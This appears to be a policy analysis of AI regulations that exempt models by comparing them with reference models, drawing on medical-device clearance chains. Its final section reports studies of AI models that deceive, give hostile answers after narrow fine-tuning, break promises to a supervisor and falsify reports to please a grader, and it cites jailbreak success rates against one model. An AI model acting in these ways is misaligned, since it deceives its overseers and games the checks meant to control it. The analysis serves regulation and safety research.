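How much removing the exemption mattered depends on how heavy the duties were. The committee called them "not onerous" and noted that they applied only to models costing more than $100 million in computing power, whose developers already claimed to do most of this work. If that is right, the exemption would have spared developers little, so removing it made little difference. Opponents expected a far heavier burden. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the certification requirements "hopelessly unworkable" and said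 that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm.

Greenblatt's conclusion goes too far for models exempted before training. Nobody would ever have had to test those models for dangerous abilities, and the benchmarks behind the forecast did not measure them. After the committee's changes, every covered model needed a risk assessment before release. This improved safety, particularly for a specialised model like the one trained on genetic sequences.

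It would have been better to keep the exemption for models that had passed their tests and remove only the one based on a forecast. This would have answered the committee's complaint about judging models that do not exist. It would also have let developers of harmless models drop most of the duties after a few months of testing. Weaker models would have needed safeguards during training, but a regulator could have allowed a shorter set of tests for them afterwards, using a stronger model as the reference.

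### SB 53 and the move to disclosure

Newsom's veto message accepted the need for safety protocols but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took a lighter approach. *CalCompute* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the 8 July 2025 draft, describes a bill based on transparency. Large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and a report on each new model, but could largely choose what the protocols contained.

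That draft contained no exemption based on a comparison with another model. The nearest equivalent required a developer to disclose "how, if at all" it excluded certain models from its protocol because they posed no material catastrophic risk. A developer could have adopted its own reference-model rule, such as excluding any model weaker than one it had already tested, as long as it published the rule. Readers could then have criticised the rule, whereas under SB 1047 only a state office would have received the developer's reasons. The draft also banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would have covered a dishonest comparison between models.

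The draft also included a simpler way to reduce duplicate work: a developer releasing another model could reuse an earlier answer in its report if the reasoning had not materially changed. This would have saved the developer of a model family some writing without exempting any model from the duty to report. The legislature amended the draft further before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

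## Exemptions that compare with models nobody has approved

The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" status and California's exemption were designed to use a reference model whose own risks were low enough. Commitment 6 of the Code, which requires signatories to protect their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, has an exemption without that condition. It exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

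The exemption covers the whole commitment, so the developer doesn't have to say which attackers it intends to keep out, take the security measures in the Code's Appendix 4, or have an outside party review its security. METR's examples of what a developer would otherwise have to do are encrypting the weights, limiting unmonitored access by staff, and guarding against insiders.

### The reasoning behind the exemption

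If a thief can already download an open-weight model that is better at everything he wants to do, stealing a weaker one gives him nothing useful, and the developer could spend its security budget better elsewhere. The Code uses similar reasoning when it ends the duty to protect a model once anyone can download it.

This argument holds even if the open-weight model is dangerous, so it shows only that the new model adds little risk. A comparison with an accepted reference supports the stronger claim that the new model's risk is tolerable, because the developer has already found the reference's own risk acceptable. Nobody may have made that judgement about a model that is merely available.

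The difference matters because developers can release a model openly without anyone agreeing that they should. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found large disparities in safety practices and no commonly adopted standards for when developers should release advanced models openly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete cyber-attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the research group Epoch AI also found the model dangerous. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000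 each.

The more capable the best open-weight model is, the more models Commitment 6 exempts from its security duties, even if releasing that open-weight model was a mistake. A leaked model might also count, because the Code only requires that the parameters be publicly available for download. If someone stole a leading model and posted it online, developers of weaker models could argue that they no longer had to protect theirs.

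Once a stronger model has leaked, guarding a weaker one may achieve little. A small added risk can be a good reason to drop a duty if the duty's only purpose was to prevent that risk. But the exemption requires no careful check that the added risk is small, and security also prevents harms other than theft.

### Weaker overall but stronger in one domain

The Code doesn't specify how to decide whether one model's capabilities are "inferior" to another's. Suppose an open-weight model scores 80% on tests of hacking, programming and mathematics but 40% on virology, and a company's own model scores 70% on the first three and 60% on virology. The company's model is weaker on average (67.5% against 70%), but a thief who stole it to make a biological weapon would have a model that scores 20 points higher on virology than the open-weight one.

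In any one domain, what a thief gains is roughly

max(0, stolen model's ability − best open-weight model's ability)

and a deficit in mathematics doesn't cancel a gain in virology. The exemption should therefore apply only if the model is weaker in every domain that matters for a systemic risk. The Code's recital on interpretation supports this reading. A developer that preferred the looser reading could reply that the drafters knew how to write a risk-by-risk test, because they did so for the "similarly safe or safer" status, and chose not to here.

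The wording is stricter than the argument requires, because "at least one model" means that a single open-weight model has to be better at everything. A thief could download one open-weight model for hacking and another for biology, and would gain nothing from a stolen model that was worse than the first at hacking and worse than the second at biology. The word "inferior" also excludes ties, whereas a model can qualify as "similarly safe or safer" with scores equal to its reference model's.

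Otherwise the test is much looser, with no safety margin, no named benchmarks and no assessment of propensities. A developer must justify a "similarly safe or safer" claim in its Model Report, but the Code doesn't require a justification for the security exemption. If a developer claimed that exemption, the AI Office might have to infer it from a missing description of security measures.

### What security protects besides the weights

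Someone who breaks into a developer's systems may want to change a model rather than steal it. An intruder could train it to insert hidden flaws into the software it writes, or to leak confidential documents when it sees a certain phrase. If a million people use the model, the existence of a better one elsewhere doesn't protect them. Commitment 6 covers unauthorised access as well as theft, and the exemption's most serious flaw is probably that it removes both protections based on an argument about theft alone.

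A thief might also want a developer's filters or training methods. Developers often use separate filters to block dangerous requests, and a thief with a copy of an unreleased filter could practise getting round it in private, then attack the stronger model it protects. If a small company finds a way to train models at a tenth of the usual cost, its own model may be unremarkable, but a richer group that stole the method could build a much better one. Commitment 6 mentions the theft of models but not of methods, so a method gets only the protection given to the model and the computers it runs on.

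This matters less for a company that also has a leading model, because it must still protect that model and the infrastructure it runs on, and the same defences will often cover the weaker models and the filters. The exemption makes more difference to a company whose models are all less capable than the best open-weight model, because such a company has no security duties under Commitment 6.

The exemption also creates a timing problem. The Commission treats a model as existing from the start of its large pre-training run, when it can do almost nothing. Read literally, the Code would exempt even a future leading model from its security requirements until it overtook the best open-weight model partway through training. An intruder who got in before then could wait and steal the more capable model later. A sensible developer would secure its systems before training began, and the Code's aim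 of protecting models throughout their life cycle supports reading it to require this.

Two other duties reduce the risk this exemption creates. A signatory must still decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, considering that its safeguards might fail. A signatory that has left the weights unprotected can hardly rely on safeguards that a thief would remove, so it should assess the model much as if the model were open-weight. Security measures are among the remedies the Code lists for unacceptable risks. The AI Act also separately requires adequate cybersecurity, and the Code's exemption doesn't remove that requirement.

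### Which models the exemption reaches in late 2026

The exemption's reach depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and that gap is now a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

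The gap in hacking ability looks wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an Epoch AI index. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at 4 to 7 months for two earlier open-weight models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. For *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the institute then tested the newer Kimi model on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack. Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June.

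| Ability | Open-weight model | Closed models it has roughly caught up with | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | The best of early September 2026 | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model | The best of early June 2026 | Raschka |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | Barry |
| Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026 | AI Security Institute |

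If "inferior" refers to general ability, the exemption already applies to nearly every closed model on sale before September 2026, plus any newer model that scores below Kimi. Only the few strongest models would still be covered. Claude Fable 5.1 is roughly level with Kimi on Raschka's index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon level with Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, which uses a different scale, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra above both. Fable 5.2 has since set a new record. Unreleased models stronger than these would also need protection.

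If a model has to be weaker in every dangerous domain, fewer models qualify for the exemption. A leading model from July or August could be weaker than Kimi overall but better at hacking, and would still need protection. None of these measurements covers biological weapons or manipulation, so developers would have to compare the models on those risks themselves.

Either way, the duty to protect a leading model may last only months after its release. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks on its own. Kimi now matches the later Mythos 5 on the three ranges, so Mythos Preview may soon be exempt if it isn't already. Mythos Preview is still as able to attack a hospital's computers as it was in April, but an attacker now has less need to steal it.

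### The AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models

The Act itself uses a comparison to determine which models carry systemic-risk duties. The duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass that threshold. Under Article 52, the developer may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk.

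The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of proof for this argument on the developer, which must support it well enough to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The developer should provide benchmark results, or forecasts if the model isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's size, training data, expected tools and anything else that affects its abilities. The further the training compute exceeds the threshold, the harder the argument will probably be to make.

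A developer can't get an exemption by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a highly capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and mitigating. Arguing for an exemption doesn't suspend any duties, which apply until the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the argument.

If the facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong, the developer must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then reverse its acceptance. The Commission can also later designate the model as a systemic-risk model on other grounds.

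This procedure is much better than the one for the security exemption under Commitment 6, which lets the developer decide for itself. Acceptance removes every systemic-risk duty, but the regulator makes the decision after seeing the evidence.

The standard changes as the most advanced models improve, since the Commission says that high-impact capabilities are not a fixed level. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 and finds it far behind even the best open-weight models would have a strong case for an exemption. More companies may soon be in that position. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

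Older models benefit less, because the Commission considers whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", and the guidelines describe later requests for reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated. A model that was at the frontier when its developer notified the Commission therefore has no obvious way to lose its systemic-risk classification once others overtake it, even though it may by then be exempt from Commitment 6.

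A deeper problem is that attackers may not be able to use the most advanced models. If those models have strong safeguards, a weaker model without them may be an attacker's best option. GLM-5.3 trails the leading closed models at hacking by about half a year, so a developer in Z.ai's position might argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. Yet that model may add more to the risk of cyber-attacks than a stronger one that refuses to help. The Commission can designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced ones, and an open-weight model of this kind would be an obvious candidate.

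### Clauses that respond to a competitor's release

Some developers have written the "adds little" argument into their own safety policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might lower its required safeguards if another company released a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any reduction publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

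Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had a similar clause. If a competitor's unprotected model posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge that the overall risk was high and press the US government to regulate. Companies revise these policies often, so later versions may differ.

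Both clauses were more direct than Commitment 6 about what the comparison proves. Anthropic's would have required the company to say openly that the world had become more dangerous, but the Code doesn't require this of signatories that use its exemption.

The argument is also weaker for safeguards than for protection against theft. A thief who can steal a company's weights can probably run an open-weight model too, but safeguards on a popular chatbot also stop people who lack the skill or equipment to do that. Removing the safeguards would give those people help they don't have now. GLM-5.3's release could at most justify weaker cyber safeguards on models that are no better at hacking than GLM-5.3. A company's newest model is usually well ahead of the open-weight ones, so the argument usually fails for the model on which the company would save the most by loosening safeguards.

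## Whether an exempted model can become the next reference

A developer that has exempted one model by comparison may want to use it as the reference for the next. If a rule allows this, one full assessment can support a long chain of models, each compared only with the one before it.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule exempts a new model if it scores at most 2 points higher than its reference, and a fully assessed model scores 80% on a test of hacking skills. The next model may score 82%. If that model can serve as a reference, the one after it may score 84%. After six steps the limit is 92%, although nobody has fully assessed a model above 80%. If only fully assessed models may serve as references, all six later models have to score 82% or lower to qualify. In general, with a tolerance of d points, a model n steps later can score n × d points above the fully assessed model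 if exempted models can serve as references, but only d points above it if they can't.

A twelve-point difference in a model's score can matter a great deal. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the score is the model's chance of getting each step right. A model scoring 80% would complete the attack 11% of the time, compared with 14% for a model scoring 82% and 43% for one scoring 92%.

A developer doesn't have to use the whole tolerance at every step. But developers usually want each release to be better than the last, so small changes in risk are more likely to add up than to cancel out.

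Chance makes this worse when tests are imprecise. Suppose the first reference has a true ability of 60% on a single 500-question benchmark, and the tolerance is 6.2 points. Each of the next six models is truly 3.1 points better than the one before, and the developer compares each pair on fresh questions. There is about a 40% chance that all six models pass, and the last has a true ability of 78.6%. It would almost never pass if the developer compared it directly with the first reference. Testing on more benchmarks helps a lot. If the models improved equally on ten independent benchmarks, the whole chain would almost never pass.

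### Falling scores under SB 1047

California's SB 1047 expressly allowed chains, but its April text required each new model to score lower than its reference on every relevant benchmark. As long as the scores were right and the benchmarks stayed the same, the third model in a chain would also score below the first, so its developer could have compared it with the first directly. A chain therefore gave developers almost no extra leeway.

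Exempted models' scores might have been wrong, because developers could claim the exemption based on a forecast they never had to check. Suppose a tested model scores 70%. A second company predicts its own model will score 65% and exempts it, but the finished model scores 74%. A third company then uses the second company's model as its reference and plans a model that will score 73%. That is below the reference's score but above the score of the only model anyone has tested for hazardous capabilities.

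The third company might still have had duties under the bill, because "reliance on an unreasonable" exemption didn't relieve a developer of them. The drafters probably had a developer's own exemption in mind, but the wording could also cover a company that relied on another developer's.

A change of benchmarks could also break the downward order. The second model might score below the first on the tests commonly used in 2025 but above it on those used in 2027. A third model that scores slightly below the second on the newer tests could then be more capable than the first.

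Abilities that the benchmarks didn't measure could rise while every score fell. A series of developers might each train on a little more biological data and a little less of everything else. Each model would do worse than its reference on general tests but be better at designing viruses. A single comparison could miss this too, but a chain would make it harder to notice because each model would closely resemble the one before. The bill's definition of the exemption offered some protection, since the developer also had to be able to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, and a developer that knew about this trend could not honestly have certified that.

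### Two readings of the EU Code

In the EU, scores could rise along a chain of models, because the Code disregards a negligible margin of error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Each increase is judged only against the immediate reference, so six immaterial increases could add up to a material one. This can happen only if a "similarly safe or safer model" can itself become a safe reference model, a question Samwald and colleagues don't settle outright.

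The text gives good grounds for thinking that an exempted model can't become the next reference. Appendix 2.1 requires a reference model to have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", unless the model dates from before July 2025. If an exempted model's reference loses its status and the signatory can't find another, Appendix 2.2 requires the signatory to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that same process. This implies that the exempted model hadn't already completed the full process.

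The glossary gives this reading a little more support, because it lists safe reference models and "similarly safe or safer models" as separate examples of similar models. But items on a list of examples can overlap.

One argument for allowing chains is that a developer that uses the exemption still completes the process the Code requires. Measure 1.2 divides that process into four steps: identifying the risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and adding safeguards if they aren't. A model with the status goes through all four. Appendix 3.5, which covers the analysis, requires outside evaluators "unless" the model qualifies. A developer that uses the exemption is therefore still following the rules for that step.

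A developer that couldn't find a qualified evaluator can apparently still use its model as a reference. It is hard to explain why a missing outside test should make the assessment incomplete for an exempted model but not for that developer's model. The drafters also could have excluded exempted models in a few words, but they didn't.

The stricter reading is still the better one. Appendix 2.2 specifically addresses models that have the status and treats their assessment as unfinished. It has no such language for a developer that couldn't find an evaluator, and that developer must also allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The looser reading would also undermine the Code's purpose, because successive models could move further from the last full assessment. But a developer could defend that reading in good faith, so the AI Office should settle the question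 in guidance.

The stricter reading should apply risk by risk. In the earlier example, the medium model failed the comparison for cyber-attacks, so outside evaluators tested it for that risk. It could reasonably serve as a reference for cyber-attacks but not for the three risks on which it used the exemption.

Even if the Code allows chains, they would do less damage than a chain of wrong forecasts under SB 1047. A signatory still has to evaluate every model itself, so it should notice if the sixth model has become dangerous. But the last model that independent evaluators examined might be 12 points weaker than the one on sale.

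Chains would also complicate the six-month rule. If new evidence disqualifies the first model as a reference, the second model's six months begin. If the second model remains a valid reference until its six months end, the third model's six months begin only at that point. After six such steps, the last model's period would end three years after the first model was disqualified. The Code should normally prevent this, because evidence against the first model will often be reasonable grounds to doubt the later ones too.

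### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The best record of long chains comes from medical devices in the United States. Under the 510(k) pathway, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device if its maker shows it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The FDA rarely requires clinical trials for this. The predicate may itself have been cleared through the same pathway, and the oldest predicates date from before 1976, when makers did not yet have to prove their devices were safe.

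*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traces the ancestry of 77 meshes (implants that support damaged tissue) that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh cited a single predicate but had 33 ancestors, spread over an average of seven generations. Of the 74 meshes with usable records, 52 could be traced to a mesh from before 1976, and missing records cut off the search for the rest. Twelve of the 74 descended from at least one of three meshes recalled for design or material flaws that had seriously harmed patients.

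The Code's clause on older models could have a similar effect to the 1976 cutoff. If the Code allows chains, a chain could begin with a model from before July 2025 that nobody has assessed under the Code.

Differences can also accumulate even if no device in the chain has a known flaw. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe how a series of small changes can produce a device that no longer resembles the one originally tested. One of their examples is a metal-on-metal hip implant that combined three features from different predicates. The combination reached the market without clinical testing, and the implant was later recalled because it shed particles.

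The Code allows a similar combination, because a signatory can use a different reference for each risk. A model might match one reference on hacking and another on manipulation, even though nobody has assessed a model with both abilities. But the signatory must also judge the overall systemic risk, which should reveal a dangerous combination if done carefully.

### Recalled predicates

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) studied whether problems pass from predicates to the devices that cite them. It identified all 156 devices cleared under 510(k) that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for devices with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The study then examined the recalled devices' predicates and the later devices that had used a recalled device as a predicate.

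They could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 later devices, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices that relied on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

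The association is strong, but it doesn't show that bad predicates cause recalls. Some types of device are riskier than others, and matching may not have removed all of that difference. Eric Henry, a quality adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, pointed out in an interview reported in *Expert* (Schmitt, 2023) that a device that was safe when it became a predicate can also be recalled because of a later change.

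According to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device. A ban on using recalled predicates would therefore have missed most of these cases. A regulator also needs a way to reopen earlier decisions when a predicate turns out to be flawed. The Code's six-month rule provides this for AI models.

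A larger study led by Alexander Everhart covered 35,176 devices and found a similar pattern. MedTech Dive reports that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled.

In reply to the two studies, the FDA set the recalls, fewer than 150 in five years, against the total number of devices cleared this way, which is over 120,000 (Herper 2023, *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*). That is a fair point about the pathway as a whole, but it doesn't show whether a flawed predicate is a warning sign.

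Devices that go through the FDA's full premarket approval don't have fewer recalls either. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* puts the probability of a Class I recall within nine years at 5.8% for them and 0.9% for 510(k) devices. Full approval is mainly for riskier devices, such as implantable defibrillators, so the figures don't show that full approval works less well, but raw recall rates are poor evidence against clearance by comparison.

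### Chains among AI-based devices

The FDA also clears most AI-based medical devices this way. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the 159 that the agency cleared under 510(k) in 2024. These devices relied on 141 different main predicates, 137 of which had themselves been cleared under 510(k). More than a third of the predicates did not use AI.

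A device's purpose can change quickly along such a chain. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the ancestry of 98 AI-based devices that help doctors read medical images. All 25 that help with diagnosis went back to two original devices, one for breast lesions and one for bone fractures. The FDA accepted the fracture device as a predicate for Transpara, which looks for breast cancer, and Transpara then became the most common predicate for later breast-cancer devices. In the breast-lesion family, a device that detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound cited as its predicate one that detects breast lesions on ultrasound.

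The 73 devices that only flag urgent cases or point out possible abnormalities showed no such mismatches, so chains don't always drift. The FDA had defined the category for the original breast-lesion device broadly enough to include any lesion suspected of being cancer and several types of scan. A narrow definition of what counts as equivalent probably helps prevent drift. The Code's requirement that a new model raise no materially different risk scenario could also help if developers apply it strictly.

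It is less clear whether the drift has harmed patients. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), a study of devices cleared between 2019 and 2021, also found frequent changes of task, especially in radiology, but only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components. Many of the devices were new, so there had been little time for problems to appear.

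### What carries over to AI models

The figure of 6.4 doesn't apply to AI models under the Code, because it describes recalls of physical products and medical software, and no comparable record exists for the catastrophic risks that the Code covers. A flaw in a mesh may also pass directly into a copy of its design, whereas two separately trained models can get the same scores but have quite different weaknesses.

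The FDA checks the claim in each 510(k) application before the device goes on sale, and this review took a median of 151 days for the AI-based devices of 2024. The Code has no such approval step, but its absolute standard still applies to every model, whereas a finding of substantial equivalence doesn't require meeting an absolute standard.

The general problem still applies to AI models, since each comparison can look reasonable while the distance from the last thorough test keeps growing. AI developers could also go through generations much faster than device makers. The meshes' immediate predicates had entered the market about 4.5 years before them on average, so seven generations at that pace would take more than 30 years. A developer that released a model every three months would go through seven generations in 21 months, leaving little time for flaws in one model to come to light before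 the next one relied on it.

Long chains are also hard to follow. Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, notes that device makers report only the immediate predicates, which makes gradual changes difficult to track. Every device on the market for giving patients nitric oxide descended from one recalled for design flaws. The AI Office is better placed to spot such patterns, because signatories must justify their choice of reference in each Model Report, and the Office could link these reports into a family tree.

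The simplest remedy is a fixed reference point. The US FDA uses one for generic drugs, which it rates by their equivalence to a designated "reference-listed drug", according to RAPS's *Therapeutic equivalence*.

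## Whether matching benchmark scores mean matching risk

Even a single comparison with a fully assessed reference model rests on an assumption: if a new model scores no higher than the reference and has no known difference that matters, it is no more dangerous. A rough formula shows how much this takes for granted. The expected harm from a model is about

number of uses × share of uses in which a user or the model attempts something harmful × chance that the attempt succeeds × damage if it does

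Benchmarks mostly measure the chance of success. Two models with equal scores pose equal risk only if the other factors that determine risk also match, and the EU Code relies largely on its condition about known differences to check this.

### Harmful behaviour without higher scores

The best evidence that a model's behaviour can change independently of its ability comes from research on fine-tuning. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as advice to break the law or claims that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate rose to about 50% with the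 newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

In control experiments, training on secure code didn't cause the problem, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The flawed code was the same with or without these requests, so a developer that reviewed only the code would have found no difference between two models that behaved very differently. A test of safeguards could also have missed the change, because the misaligned models typically still refused openly harmful requests.

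GPT-4o might also have become less able in the process, in which case the bad answers could partly reflect confusion. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons. They left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. They measured ability with three ordinary benchmarks, covering science knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

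Their misalignment shift is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the room left for it to increase:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning, a shift of 0.306 would raise the rate to about 44%. The table gives each model's average over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Change in ability (points) | Misalignment shift | Change in coherent answers (points) |
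|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | 0.565 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | 0.306 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | 0.236 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | 0.220 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 | 0.217 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | 0.197 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | 0.079 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | 0.001 | −0.1 |

In six of the eight models, ability scores changed by less than two points, while the misalignment shift ranged from almost nothing to 0.306. The fine-tuned versions of Llama scored slightly lower on average than the original and behaved much worse. The average fine-tuned Llama would have met a rule that a new model may score no higher than its reference on these three benchmarks.

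Fine-tuning itself did not cause the shift. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, the shift was close to zero. But they ran each combination only once and relied on AI judges. They also excluded incoherent answers, which became much more common in most of the models, so the figures cover a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers. A careful developer would also have seen from the loss of coherence that something had gone wrong.

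The effect varied by risk. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons increased least, with no model's average shift above 0.176, while deception increased in every model. Benchmark comparisons are therefore probably less reliable for loss of control and manipulation than for these weapons.

A developer can't safely assume that the smaller models in a family are less prone to this. Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker models, which supports that assumption, but the larger study found no clear relationship with size. In the larger study, Qwen3-8B shifted more than Qwen3-32B, and the two Gemma-3 models shifted by nearly the same amount although one is three times the size of the other. The two newest models shifted least, but the result for Qwen3.8 may only mean that the fine-tuning method reached too little of its unusual architecture.

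### A single behaviour score isn't enough

Adding a benchmark of bad behaviour to the comparison would help, but one overall score can miss large differences in particular kinds of behaviour. Besides running their own tests, Domingues and colleagues asked every fine-tuned model the eight questions that most research on emergent misalignment uses. On average, models trained on one of the mathematics datasets gave no misaligned answers to these questions, yet their deception shift was 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour.

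The choice of test can also change how large a problem appears. In the 2026 paper *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, but a developer that used only MASK, an honesty benchmark, would have seen a moderate decline in its score, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

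These experiments are relevant even though no serious developer would release a model it had deliberately trained on flawed code. A developer usually trains its medium and small models separately from the large one, and some of the extra data may be worse than it looks. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an extreme case. The researchers made a GPT-4.1 model misaligned and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model became misaligned too.

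This concern is practical because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones. If the larger model is the reference, the small one may only pick up faults that the reference already has. But training on another model's output could introduce a new fault that nobody would find by reading that output.

### Promises broken by versions of o3

Fine-tuning on bad data is an artificial way to change a model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores the model's work, and behaviour that scores well becomes more common. They asked whether the model was learning to do what its users and developers wanted or whatever it expected the grader to reward.

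What the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants normally coincide, so the researchers created a conflict. They trained one copy of a model version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents stating that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished by any means. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

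| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also measured harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 kinds of task. The grader's influence on these choices also grew, while conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, produced much smaller changes.

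Højmark and colleagues didn't hold ability constant between the early and late versions, and reinforcement learning generally makes a model more capable. Their results therefore don't show that equally capable versions behave differently. A late version would probably outscore an early one and so fail the Code's benchmark condition.

The two copies of the late version are a more telling comparison because they started from the same parameters, so their programming ability was presumably almost the same. Yet one broke its promise nearly ten times as often as the other. A model's honesty in a test may thus depend on what it has learned about graders. If a small model and its reference both behave well because they have learned that honesty scores well, equal results don't show that they will behave alike when nobody is grading them.

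These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The effect of training also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues examined models that others had trained to cheat on tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

### From test scores to help for attackers

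For cyber-attacks and biological and similar weapons, much of the danger comes from people who use a model. The Code's descriptions of both risks mention "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. A light-weight benchmark measures only what the model can do alone on a set of tasks.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that tests of ability leave out whether attackers would adopt a model, what it would save them, and how much damage they could then do. When they considered these factors for models used as hacking assistants, they judged the risk only moderate. The models readily complied with requests and were moderately accurate, but their help gave attackers limited advantages. AI has become far better at hacking since early 2025, so that risk judgment is out of date, but the argument about what ability tests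 omit still holds.

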